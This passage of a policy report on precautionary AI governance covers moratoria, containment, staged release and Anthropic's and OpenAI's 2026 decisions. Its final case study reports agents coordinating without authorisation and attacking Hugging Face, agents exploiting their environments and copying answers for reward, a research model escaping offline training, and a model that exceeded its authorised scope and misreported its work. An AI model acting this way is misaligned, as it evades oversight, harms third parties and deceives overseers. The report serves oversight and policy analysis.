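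The Anthropic exercise fits this report's definition of deliberation only loosely. Participants could propose principles and vote on other people's, but they could not reply to one another. The organisers could find points of agreement among Americans who disagreed on much else, but could not learn whether an argument would have changed anyone's mind. OpenAI did ask for reasons, also without discussion, and explained which suggestions it had declined. Doing so comes closer to a duty to respond than what most governments accept. Both companies chose the question and decided what to do with the answers.

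None of the five groups considered a particular release or a threshold for withholding a dangerous model, so evidence that citizens can deliberate usefully about those decisions has to come from other technologies.

### Experts and the search for consensus

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) describes a deliberation among more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including academics, officials, campaigners and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, all speaking for themselves. The writers drew up proposals from earlier research agendas and sent them to a 14-member steering committee and everyone attending a meeting in Singapore on 18 and 19 May. The text went through several rounds of comments and was meant to contain "points of broad consensus".

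The organisers made agreement easier by limiting the subject to technical safety research and leaving out policy. They reasoned that competitors lose little by sharing safety work, as Boeing and Airbus do. The approach seems to have worked, since Chinese and American developers contributed to the same list of priorities. The list includes tests that still work when a model recognises them, and safeguards that remain effective after someone modifies a published model.

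However, people agree much more easily on what to study than on what to allow. The account of the process mentions no votes or minority statements. The document warns that a major biological attack using AI may be possible within months or years, but readers cannot tell whether nearly all the contributors believe this or the doubters chose not to object. In Stirling's terms, the process "closes down". That does little harm in a list of research topics, but it would do much more if a government treated the document as a forecast.

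The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by 29 governments, sets out disagreements among experts and makes no policy recommendations. Its first full edition, published in January 2025, described how experts were divided over loss of control. Some considered it implausible, some thought it likely, and others saw a modest chance that deserved attention because the harm would be so severe. This describes the state of knowledge better than a compromise sentence would have. It would be better still if it included how many experts held each view and what evidence would change their minds.

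### Too slow, too technical, captured or secret?

Citizens can deliberate about questions that outlast any one AI model, such as how strong the evidence of danger must be before a developer holds a model back. Officials can then apply the answer quickly, without a new deliberation for each model. This helps address a common criticism, that AI moves too fast for deliberation. Almost a year passed between when the British government confirmed the GM debate and the debate's last meeting, and the gain-of-function pause lasted more than three years. A developer might release several models in that time. For a narrow question, though, a day's discussion can be enough, as it was in Taiwan.

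AI may also speed up deliberation. In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind reported that British participants preferred group statements drafted by a language model to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. Such a tool is good at finding wording that most people can accept, but that wording can leave out a minority's objection. Haste also caused problems in the GM debate, and one lesson in FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004) is that these exercises need careful design and shouldn't be rushed. In an emergency, officials have to act first, and deliberation can then help decide how long the measure should last.

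Another complaint is that the subject is too technical for the public. In the 2003 survey, only 19 per cent of people felt well informed about GM food, yet 81 per cent thought the general public should have a part in decisions about it. These views are compatible if the decisions involve values as well as facts. A citizen who cannot check whether a developer's filter stops requests for help with a weapon can still hear two specialists disagree about it, ask each what would prove them wrong, and say how much uncertainty she would accept in return for faster medical research. The 77 British recruits managed a comparable task in two weeks with little support.

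This defence depends heavily on who the specialists are. If most of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them, a panel can hear two experts who share the same point of view. Organisers would have to look for critics in universities and civil society and among former employees, and pay them for their time.

Sponsors can also capture a deliberation by restricting its money and time, without interfering in the discussion. The GM board had to fight the government for both, and one of its members or organisers recalls in an Open University programme that they got the budget doubled and won a significant extension. Michael Meacher, an environment minister until 2003, says in the same programme that the exercise was "cheese-paring" because the government did not want too many people involved. A developer that sponsors a deliberation also controls much of the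 evidence.

The usual remedy is to have an independent board choose the participants, write the briefing papers and publish the result, using money that the sponsor can't withdraw. The GM debate had such a board and independent evaluators, but it still had little effect. Independence protects the findings from the sponsor but can't make the sponsor act on them. For that, the sponsor has to name, before it knows the result, the official who will reply and the date of the reply. A company that refuses to do this is conducting market research, because it remains free to ignore the findings.

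Secrecy is the hardest objection to answer because some of the relevant facts are dangerous. A panel assessing a model's skill in biology can't publish the prompts that produced the most alarming answers. But people rarely need to know how to do an experiment to decide whether it should be allowed, and the gain-of-function review suggests that much of the deliberation can still be public. Gryphon's long analysis was available to anyone, and scientists discussed the purposes and dangers of the experiments at open meetings.

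When details do matter, a small group with security clearance can examine them and report its conclusions, its level of confidence and any dissent to a public panel. Because the panel has to trust this group, the panel should have a say in choosing its members. Organisers should also require anyone who withholds a fact to say why. A method for making a virus and a figure that would embarrass a company before a share sale may both be marked confidential, but only the method would help an attacker. The health department's committee kept even its approvals and reasons from the public, and this secrecy did far more to protect officials from criticism than to protect the public from a virus.

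## Choosing measures, staging them and lifting them

After the deliberation, the accountable official must choose a measure, and her options go well beyond approval and prohibition. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) treats a research grant or a public warning as a possible precautionary measure, and accepts that doing nothing is sometimes the right response. The table lists eight measures, roughly from least to most restrictive.

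| Measure | Example for AI | How it usually ends |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Checking logs of what agents do | Money or attention runs out |
| Disclosure | Publishing test results and incidents | It seldom ends, but the reports may become routine |
| Liability | Damages from a developer whose carelessness causes harm | Legislators cap it or grant immunity |
| Containment | Training on computers cut off from the internet | The developer relaxes the barriers |
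| Licensing | A regulator's permission before training or release | The regulator exempts whole classes of product |
| Conditional release | Access for vetted users only | The developer widens access |
| Moratorium | No training above a set size until a condition holds | The date passes, or someone decides that the condition holds |
| Ban | No models with a particular ability | Legislators repeal it |

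Liability doesn't require anyone to predict the harm, since a developer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to look for them. But a company can't pay more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit is far less effective at preventing catastrophes than at preventing ordinary accidents. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes and supports Dario Amodei's view that AI laws should supplement liability, and that obeying them should not protect a company from being sued.

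### The Commission's conditions, applied to a pause

The European Commission wrote its communication on the precautionary principle partly to stop governments from using precaution as disguised protectionism. Under the communication, a precautionary measure should be proportional to the chosen level of protection, non-discriminatory and consistent with similar measures. Officials should examine the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, and review the measure as the science develops. They may also assign responsibility for producing the missing evidence. For example, a government that stopped all AI training runs above a set amount of computing power for six months should compare the costs and benefits of the pause with those of letting the runs continue, and review the pause as new evidence arrives.

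Proportionality requires officials to use a less restrictive measure if it would protect people equally well. The Commission says a total ban may be excessive for some dangers and the only adequate response to others. For AI, the right measure depends on when the harm can occur. Filters or a delayed release might protect people as well as a pause in training if the worry is that criminals will ask a public chatbot for help. But a rule about release would come too late to prevent spies from stealing the weights or an agent from escaping during training.

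Non-discrimination requires officials to treat comparable cases alike and different cases differently unless they have an objective reason not to. A pause that covered only foreign developers would be suspect, and Majone (2002) points out that even the Commission admits precaution can serve as disguised protectionism. A pause can also favour some domestic companies by protecting the market share of whoever already sells the best model. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) asked whether the chief executives who called for a slowdown in September 2026 wanted safety or a strategic retreat. A limit based on computing power looks neutral, but it would cover large harmless models and miss small dangerous ones.

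For consistency, the measure should resemble those in equivalent fields where the data are complete. Aviation is a possible comparison. Regulators worldwide grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 after two crashes killed 346 people, and the American regulator kept it grounded for 20 months. A six-month halt is therefore not unusually long. But the regulators grounded one aircraft model with a known record of accidents, and airlines kept flying others. The closest AI equivalent would be to stop one kind of training, such as training agents to attack computer systems, while other work continued.

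The comparison of costs and benefits covers the short and long term and includes non-financial effects. The Commission gives public health more weight than economic considerations, but this doesn't determine whether to pause AI development, because a pause could prevent some deaths and cause others.

A pause of fixed length fits worst with the Commission's requirement for review, under which a measure lasts as long as the data are inadequate and the risk is too high to impose on society. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but no major laboratory did. The signatories wanted experts to use the time to write safety protocols, but they did not say what should happen if six months passed without any.

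Assigning responsibility for producing evidence during a pause is also difficult, because researchers learn about a new generation of models mostly by training one. The government would have to decide which experiments could continue, who would pay for them and who would publish the results. The Commission notes that where products need prior approval, the law may make an exception for testing. A similar exemption would let developers train a model in a sealed facility to study it, which would turn the pause into a form of containment.

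### Provisional measures in trade law

In one field, the duty to review has legal force. The World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and on animal and plant health, known as the SPS agreement (for "sanitary and phytosanitary"), normally requires governments to support restrictions with adequate science. Article 5.7 is an exception for provisional measures. According to Prevost (2005), the negotiators included it because governments generally regard temporary action on insufficient evidence as legitimate. WTO judges have found four requirements in the text, and a government must meet all of them:

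- The relevant scientific evidence is insufficient.
- The government bases its measure on the pertinent information that is available.
- It seeks the further information needed for a more objective assessment.
- It reviews the measure within a reasonable period.

The judges decide what is reasonable case by case, based partly on how hard the information is to get. Japan lost a case in 1999 over a rule that made exporters prove, for each variety of fruit, that their treatment killed a moth. Japan had not reviewed the rule in about four years, although the missing data would have been fairly easy to collect. The Commission adds that governments should not use tight budgets or other political priorities to excuse long delays.

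Japan lost again in 2003, over restrictions on American apples that it feared would carry the bacterial disease fire blight. The judges held that Article 5.7 applies when there is too little evidence to assess the risk, and that remaining doubt about a well-studied disease isn't enough to invoke it.

A government might also adopt a justified measure and then do no research. Lang (2008) finds the legal position unclear and argues that the government should have to do the research but should not lose the measure if it fails to. This is sensible, since officials' neglect does not make a food any safer. But it gives a government that likes its restriction little reason to hurry.

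Article 5.7 does not cover AI training, but its requirements are a good template for a pause. Loss of control probably qualifies as a risk with insufficient evidence, and the incidents involving agents are pertinent information. The duties to investigate and review are harder to meet because they need a research programme, a budget and someone who must report by a set date.

### From moratorium to containment: recombinant DNA

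In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in rodents. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and Berg postponed the experiment. By 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had developed a simple way to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria, so many laboratories could soon do similar work.

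In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and inserting DNA from animal viruses. Scientists appear to have deferred them. The letter also asked NIH to prepare guidelines.

About 150 people, nearly all scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed to replace the moratorium with containment that matched each experiment's estimated danger. Physical containment ranged from ordinary good practice to sealed laboratories. Biological containment meant using weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. The participants still wanted to defer a few experiments, such as those with DNA from the most dangerous pathogens.

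NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment, and prohibited some experiments and any deliberate release into the environment. That summer the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier work at Harvard and MIT until a board of ordinary citizens had examined it. The board recommended in early 1977 that the work go ahead with some extra safeguards, and the city agreed.

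The evidence that followed was mostly reassuring. Volunteers in Britain swallowed the laboratory strain of *E. coli*, and it died out within days. Specialists who met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 concluded that researchers were very unlikely to turn this strain into an epidemic germ by accident. NIH scientists working in a high-security laboratory put the DNA of a mouse virus into the bacteria, gave the bacteria to mice, and found that the DNA was far less infectious this way than the virus itself. NIH relaxed the guidelines from the start of 1979 and had exempted most experiments by 1982.

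This is close to an ideal sequence for a precautionary measure. The moratorium was narrow and lasted seven months. Containment then allowed scientists to do the experiments that justified relaxing it. They had a strong motive to comply and produce evidence because they wanted to get on with their work. But their success owed something to luck. If the bacteria had proved dangerous, companies and universities with large investments in the technique would have had the opposite motive.

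The organisers reached agreement partly by limiting the agenda to laboratory safety. They left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes, and gave the public almost no role. Soviet scientists attended the meeting while their government was secretly building a huge biological weapons programme, which later used genetic engineering. The NIH guidelines applied only to institutions that received NIH funding, so companies followed them voluntarily.

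AI developers could move from a moratorium to containment, as biologists did, but they lack an equivalent of the *E. coli* experiments. Biologists could test whether the strain survived in the gut and rely on the result in later experiments with that strain. Showing that one AI model cannot escape provides little evidence about its successor.

### A stage gate for geoengineering: SPICE

The British project Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering (SPICE) studied whether particles high in the atmosphere could cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight. Its engineers planned to pump about 150 litres of water up a one-kilometre hose held by a balloon over a disused airfield in Norfolk, to see how the hose and balloon behaved in the wind. The water was harmless, but the test would have been a step towards equipment that could alter the climate.

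The project's funder, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, therefore set up a stage gate, a point at which work stops until stated conditions are met. In June 2011, an independent panel judged the test against five criteria.

| Criterion | The panel's finding |
|---|---|
| The team has identified the risks of the test, can manage them, and they are acceptable | Met |
| The test complies with the relevant regulations | Met |
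| The team communicates the nature and purpose of the project clearly | More work needed |
| The team has described possible applications and impacts, and arranged to review them | More work needed |
| The team has ways to find out what the public and stakeholders think | More work needed |

In September the council postponed the test to give the team time for this work. Campaign groups asked the government to cancel it. In May 2012 the project's leader, Matthew Watson, announced that the test would not take place. He cited the lack of international rules for geoengineering experiments and a patent application that two people connected with the project had filed before it began. The application raised suspicion that someone involved might profit from the technology. Laboratory and computer studies continued.

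A regulator concerned only with physical danger would have approved the SPICE test, so the gate raised questions that an ordinary safety review would have missed. But the team couldn't write international rules for geoengineering by itself. If a gate requires something the applicant can't supply, someone else must be responsible for supplying it. Otherwise the gate becomes a ban, even though nobody decided to impose one. SPICE ended without anyone deciding whether a similar test would be acceptable, or under what rules.

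### Staged duties in the EU code

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice accept both the recital on precaution discussed earlier and a system of stages for their most advanced models. Each company writes a framework that sorts risks into tiers, mostly by what a model can do. A tier for cyberattacks, for example, might start when a model can break into a well-defended network without human help. At least one tier must be above any that the company's models have reached, and the company describes the safeguards it expects to need at that tier.

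The company also sets trigger points for lighter evaluations between its full assessments. These are different from the triggers for precaution discussed so far. They can depend on time, the computing power used in training, the stage of development or wider access for users. The company has agreed not to proceed if it finds the risk unacceptable, and it may have to restrict or withdraw a model already on sale.

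The duties continue after release. The company reassesses its framework at least once a year. It generally updates its report to the EU's AI Office on its most capable models at least every six months, and sooner if something undermines its reasons for considering a model acceptable. After a serious incident, it sends a first report within a deadline that depends on the harm:

| Incident | Deadline after the company learns of its model's involvement |
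|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious security breach, such as theft of the weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

This system covers much of what the Commission wanted in 2000, particularly review and responsibility for evidence. Its main weakness is that companies define their own tiers and decide what is acceptable, so two companies could treat the same ability differently. The AI Office can challenge them, but it depends heavily on what they report. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, though the AI Act still applies to its models. The stages also concern danger and safeguards much more than purpose or public opinion, the criteria that delayed SPICE.

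### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Anthropic used to promise more than this. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the company's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed it to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original promise to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

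Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force from 24 February 2026, removed this commitment. Anthropic said that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If one paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The company said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also cited heightened competition and the lack of effective regulation.

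The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends to the whole industry. The company promises to publish reports every three to six months that explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. If its argument for proceeding depends heavily on the risk that rivals already create, its board and an independent trust must approve the report. Anthropic still promises to delay models that could dramatically accelerate research, but only in two situations:

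| Situation | Promise to delay? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Yes, until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every relevant competitor can make such an argument | Yes, until it matches their safeguards |
| It is in a close race and at least one competitor is careless | No |

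A promise to stop would hurt Anthropic most in a close race with a careless competitor. The company also thinks stopping would do the least good in that situation, so its policy is at least consistent. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises by laboratories worthless. They have a point, because rivals and governments can't rely much on a commitment that a company can drop when it becomes burdensome. Anthropic had issued four further revisions of the policy by 8 July.

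### When restraint moves the hazard

Climate economists call a related problem carbon leakage, which occurs when a tax on emissions drives a factory to a country without one. Suppose a share *s* of the activity that one developer gives up moves to rivals, where each unit of it is *r* times as hazardous. Restraint then reduces the total hazard only if

*s* × *r* < 1.

If 40 per cent of the activity moves to rivals who are twice as hazardous, the hazard from that activity falls by a fifth, but if they are three times as hazardous, it rises by a fifth. Nobody has measured *s* or *r* for AI, and a developer that wants to continue has an interest in believing both are high. The formula leaves out the effect of leaders on followers. Rivals who copy a leading developer's methods may slow down when that developer does, and they may take fewer risks if they no longer fear falling behind.

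The same problem arises between states. In a passage from his second essay, reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If China kept its pace, a six-week pause by every American company would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead, and a six-month pause would use up at least half of it, possibly all. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is larger and that the United States has other ways to slow China down.

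### Proposals for slowing together

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of the leading AI companies signed a statement on the pace of AI development. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warns that automated AI research could outpace people's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but they did not ask for a slowdown itself. Their request resembles radical optionality, but is more specific about which option to keep open.

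On 12 September, the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). An essay Amodei published that day prompted the exchange. It set out three steps, which he recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026): companies would admit embedded evaluators, democratic governments and industry would jointly govern the pace of AI, and the United States would seek safety agreements with China while keeping its export controls.

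Cooperation with China is the hardest step, because export controls are meant to hold back the same country that the United States would be asking to slow down. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* calls such an agreement an extremely complex form of arms control, and quotes Anthropic's view that it would take several well-resourced laboratories in several countries. Later in September, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline can stop a government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it cannot show either side how much the other is training, which anyone enforcing an agreed pause would need to know.

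In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei described a precaution that Anthropic had taken alone. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to better protect the weights and improve the model's alignment. Pretraining is the long and expensive stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if necessary. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training any model that advanced the frontier before using it for research meant to make later models more capable.

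UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that dozens of engineers had moved from improving abilities to safety and related work, with more than 100 other employees to follow, though smaller research projects continued. In the Commission's terms, the delay was proportional to the stated danger, because better protection for the weights is most useful before a more capable model exists. Since Anthropic was in a close race, its new policy did not require the delay, so the company was more cautious than it had promised to be.

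Amodei wants Congress to require such precautions. He proposes risk assessments, independent testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and control of the overall pace. Companies would have to assess a model before training it and before using it internally, and a regulator could block the release of any that was too dangerous. He would let states go further than the federal law in most areas.

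OpenAI published its own proposal a few hours later. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) describes limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which could rise as confidence in safety grew. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, starting with people's ability to monitor the model. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes OpenAI as wanting common standards so that more cautious developers aren't put at a disadvantage. OpenAI had paused some work in September, which it said put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

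OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the words that actually appear in a text the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, … *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

exp[−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*].

A model that gave each correct word a probability of one eighth would have a perplexity of 8, and a lower perplexity means better predictions. Perplexity doesn't have the kind of ceiling that is a problem for METR's tasks. But regulators would have to make every company use the same text and split it into units in the same way. Further training can also make a model a much better agent without improving its predictions, so a limit on perplexity alone would miss some of the most concerning abilities.

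### The case against slowing

Amodei calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei does not explain how the company would find out, or whether he would support a pause that included everyone. Both questions are fair. If China's participation would remove Amodei's objection, diplomats should be working on verification. Otherwise, the dispute is about benefits and safety, which diplomats can do little to settle.

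Slowing development could also cause a sudden jump later. During a pause in training, chip factories would keep running and researchers would still find better methods. If the largest training runs normally grow fourfold in a year, the first runs after a six-month pause could be twice as large as the last ones before it. Developers would then skip intermediate models they might have learned from. The pause would still be worthwhile if safeguards improved faster than the unused chips and methods accumulated, but that would depend on how people used the time.

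Outsiders may not be able to tell whether a company has paused. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a personal blog, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training schedule, and that the company alone decides when its security is good enough. The blogger accepts that Anthropic delayed something, because the prospectus for its November share sale mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. He also objects that Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work and is exempt from the 14-day wait. Embedded evaluators could check both points, but Mowshowitz reports that laboratories have not given evaluators all the promised access.

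These criticisms are better reasons to doubt voluntary pauses than to oppose all pauses. According to the same blogger, Amodei wants Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every frontier laboratory. Inspectors could check whether laboratories followed such a rule. It would also reduce the disadvantage to any one American company relative to the others, but not the disadvantage to American companies as a group relative to China.

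### Grounds for tightening and lifting

Before a measure starts, officials should write down what evidence would change it. Otherwise, people who have already invested in a product or campaigned against it will argue about what should count as evidence after seeing the result. The precedents suggest the following grounds for changing a measure.

| Evidence | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| A test result past a threshold set beforehand | Tighten |
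| An incident that the safety case had treated as impossible | Tighten, and re-examine the whole case |
| A new way round a safeguard | Tighten until the developer has fixed it |
| Tests that a model passes too easily to show its limits | Do not relax; build better tests |
| Experiments showing that a necessary step towards the harm is very unlikely | Relax, as NIH did |
| A less restrictive safeguard that survives attack by outsiders | Replace the measure |
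| Activity moving to less careful developers | Extend the measure to them or, if that is impossible, reconsider it |

A long period without accidents is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If a moratorium has stopped the activity, the lack of accidents shows nothing about how dangerous the activity is. Under conditional release, it is evidence only about the users and uses that the conditions allowed. Complaints about a measure's cost are a reason to look for a cheaper one that protects people equally well, not evidence that the danger was exaggerated.

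It is tempting to tighten on weak evidence and relax only on strong evidence, particularly where a mistake would be irreversible. The cost of this asymmetry grows with repeated reviews. Suppose a safe model faces regular reviews. At each one, an unrestricted model has a probability *a* of suffering a false alarm that leads to restriction, and a restricted one has a probability *b* of passing the test for release. In the long run, the model spends a fraction

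*a* / (*a* + *b*)

of its time under restriction. With *a* at 10 per cent and *b* at 50 per cent, this is about 17 per cent of the time. If regulators make the release test so hard that *b* falls to 10 per cent, it is half the time. That may be acceptable for mirror life. For a useful medical program, regulators would do better to improve the test.

### Permanent by inertia, lapsed by neglect

Some temporary EU restrictions have outlasted their justification or their review. In 1989 the EU banned imports of beef from cattle treated with any of six growth hormones, and in 1998 it lost a WTO case over the ban. In 2003 it reissued the ban for five of the hormones as a provisional measure until better evidence was available, and this measure was still in place more than 20 years later.

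The other example is the EU's halt on approving genetically modified crops. *European Communities Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products* reports that the countries complaining to the WTO alleged that EU members had agreed to approve nothing more until a stricter system was in place. In 2006 a WTO panel found that the EU had in effect stopped final approvals from 1999 to 2003, causing undue delay. Because no EU institution had formally adopted the halt, it had no stated conditions or review date, and nobody was responsible for ending it. An informal understanding among AI companies to slow down could have the same defects, and might also break competition law.

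Other measures disappear because nobody maintains them, as when the US government missed its 2025 deadline for a new policy on dangerous pathogen research. A reporting rule can remain in force after the office that read the reports has lost its staff, and a threshold can go out of date, as SB 1047's cost limit soon would have.

Whoever drafts a temporary measure has to decide whether it expires or continues if nobody acts by the review date. If it expires, its opponents gain by delaying the review, and if it continues, its supporters do. When the harm would be irreversible, the measure should continue until a named official publishes reasons for lifting it. When the harm could be repaired cheaply, the measure should expire unless the official publishes reasons for renewing it. In both cases, legislators should fund research when they adopt the measure, so that the official has new evidence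 to review.

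## A worked appraisal: the release of GPT-6 Astra in 2026

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI applied several of these measures to its most capable models, including containment, monitoring, conditional release and a moratorium on some training. No law required the company to get permission before releasing GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI judged the danger itself, chose the measures and decided when they were good enough. It published enough about its reasons for outsiders to appraise the decision.

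### The July incident

On 8 July OpenAI began a set of hacking tests called ExploitGym, in which AI agents try to turn software flaws into working attacks. According to Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that nobody had authorised, and about 700 attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the tests. Astra took no part in the attack. OpenAI says the main driver was an unreleased research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol.

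Two people from METR and one from Redwood spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR had less freedom to publish its findings from its work inside Anthropic. METR thought the agents at OpenAI seemed more interested in how the scoring program worked than in stealing the test's answers, which early accounts had described as their aim.

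The attack surprised OpenAI, although the company already had evidence that its agents could behave this way. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a training run in which agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when the tools they were supposed to use failed. Some earned rewards for doing so, which reinforces the behaviour. One agent copied the answer from a program it was supposed to recreate and got credit for the task. So part of what looked like ignorance in the strict sense was a neglected warning, since anyone who had read those records with containment in mind could have described the danger in advance.

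OpenAI's rules also concentrated on release. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risks of a model rated High before deploying it, and to do so during development as well if the model reaches the top rating, Critical. OpenAI had rated Sol only High, so the requirement for development did not apply, even though the harm came from a test inside the company. OpenAI later acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered all training and other use of models with tools.

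### From "cannot rule out" to release

On the evening of 6 August OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a Critical cybersecurity rating for Astra, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. OpenAI had written this threshold before it had the evidence, as a usable trigger requires.

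OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every agent based on the model. It also promised tests by government agencies and selected safety organisations. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a developer rewards a model for completing tasks. The largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. Monitoring used roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the monitored models did.

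OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can build attacks from known software flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen those flaws in training, so it assembled 20 more recently disclosed ones. While working on these, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI was reporting to the software's maintainers. In expert-led tests, the model also got past the defences of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

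In the same post, OpenAI said it believed its safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release. The rollout began with a limited set of organisations on 3 September, 27 days after the company's public warning. Paying ChatGPT users and outside software developers were to follow within days. Only a small group of testers would get the strongest cyber functions at first. More security teams were to get them later through Daybreak Blue, an access programme for defenders.

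### After the release

On 9 September, OpenAI updated its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's main safety document, to caution that the absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave a reason for this caution. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in AISI's simulations, Astra was more likely than Sol or GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which corrupt software that other people rely on. The simulations put no real system at risk.

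In OpenAI's own test of whether a model stays within its permitted scope, by contrast, Astra had not failed once. Both sets of results could be right, because AISI counted attacks that the model carried out, and a more skilful model would score worse even if it were no more inclined to attack. But the owner of a damaged system would not care whether skill or inclination was to blame, and Astra's restraint in one artificial setting clearly did not extend to all others.

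The next escape involved a different model, a research model that was supposed to train offline but reached a public chatbot on 20 September. Mint reports that OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and that the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. In August OpenAI had said that after a highest-priority alert, staff should pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. If this alert had that priority, staff missed the deadline by about two hours, even though the monitoring system had worked well.

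OpenAI then stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* dates the restart to 1 October. The company had sent teams of agents to look for ways out of its research systems. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still had some internet connection. METR and Redwood found several more, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. OpenAI decided to train its frontier models without internet access until it had adequate safeguards.

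On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what work it had done. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations. The decision to shelve it is the best evidence that OpenAI's internal standards could stop a release.

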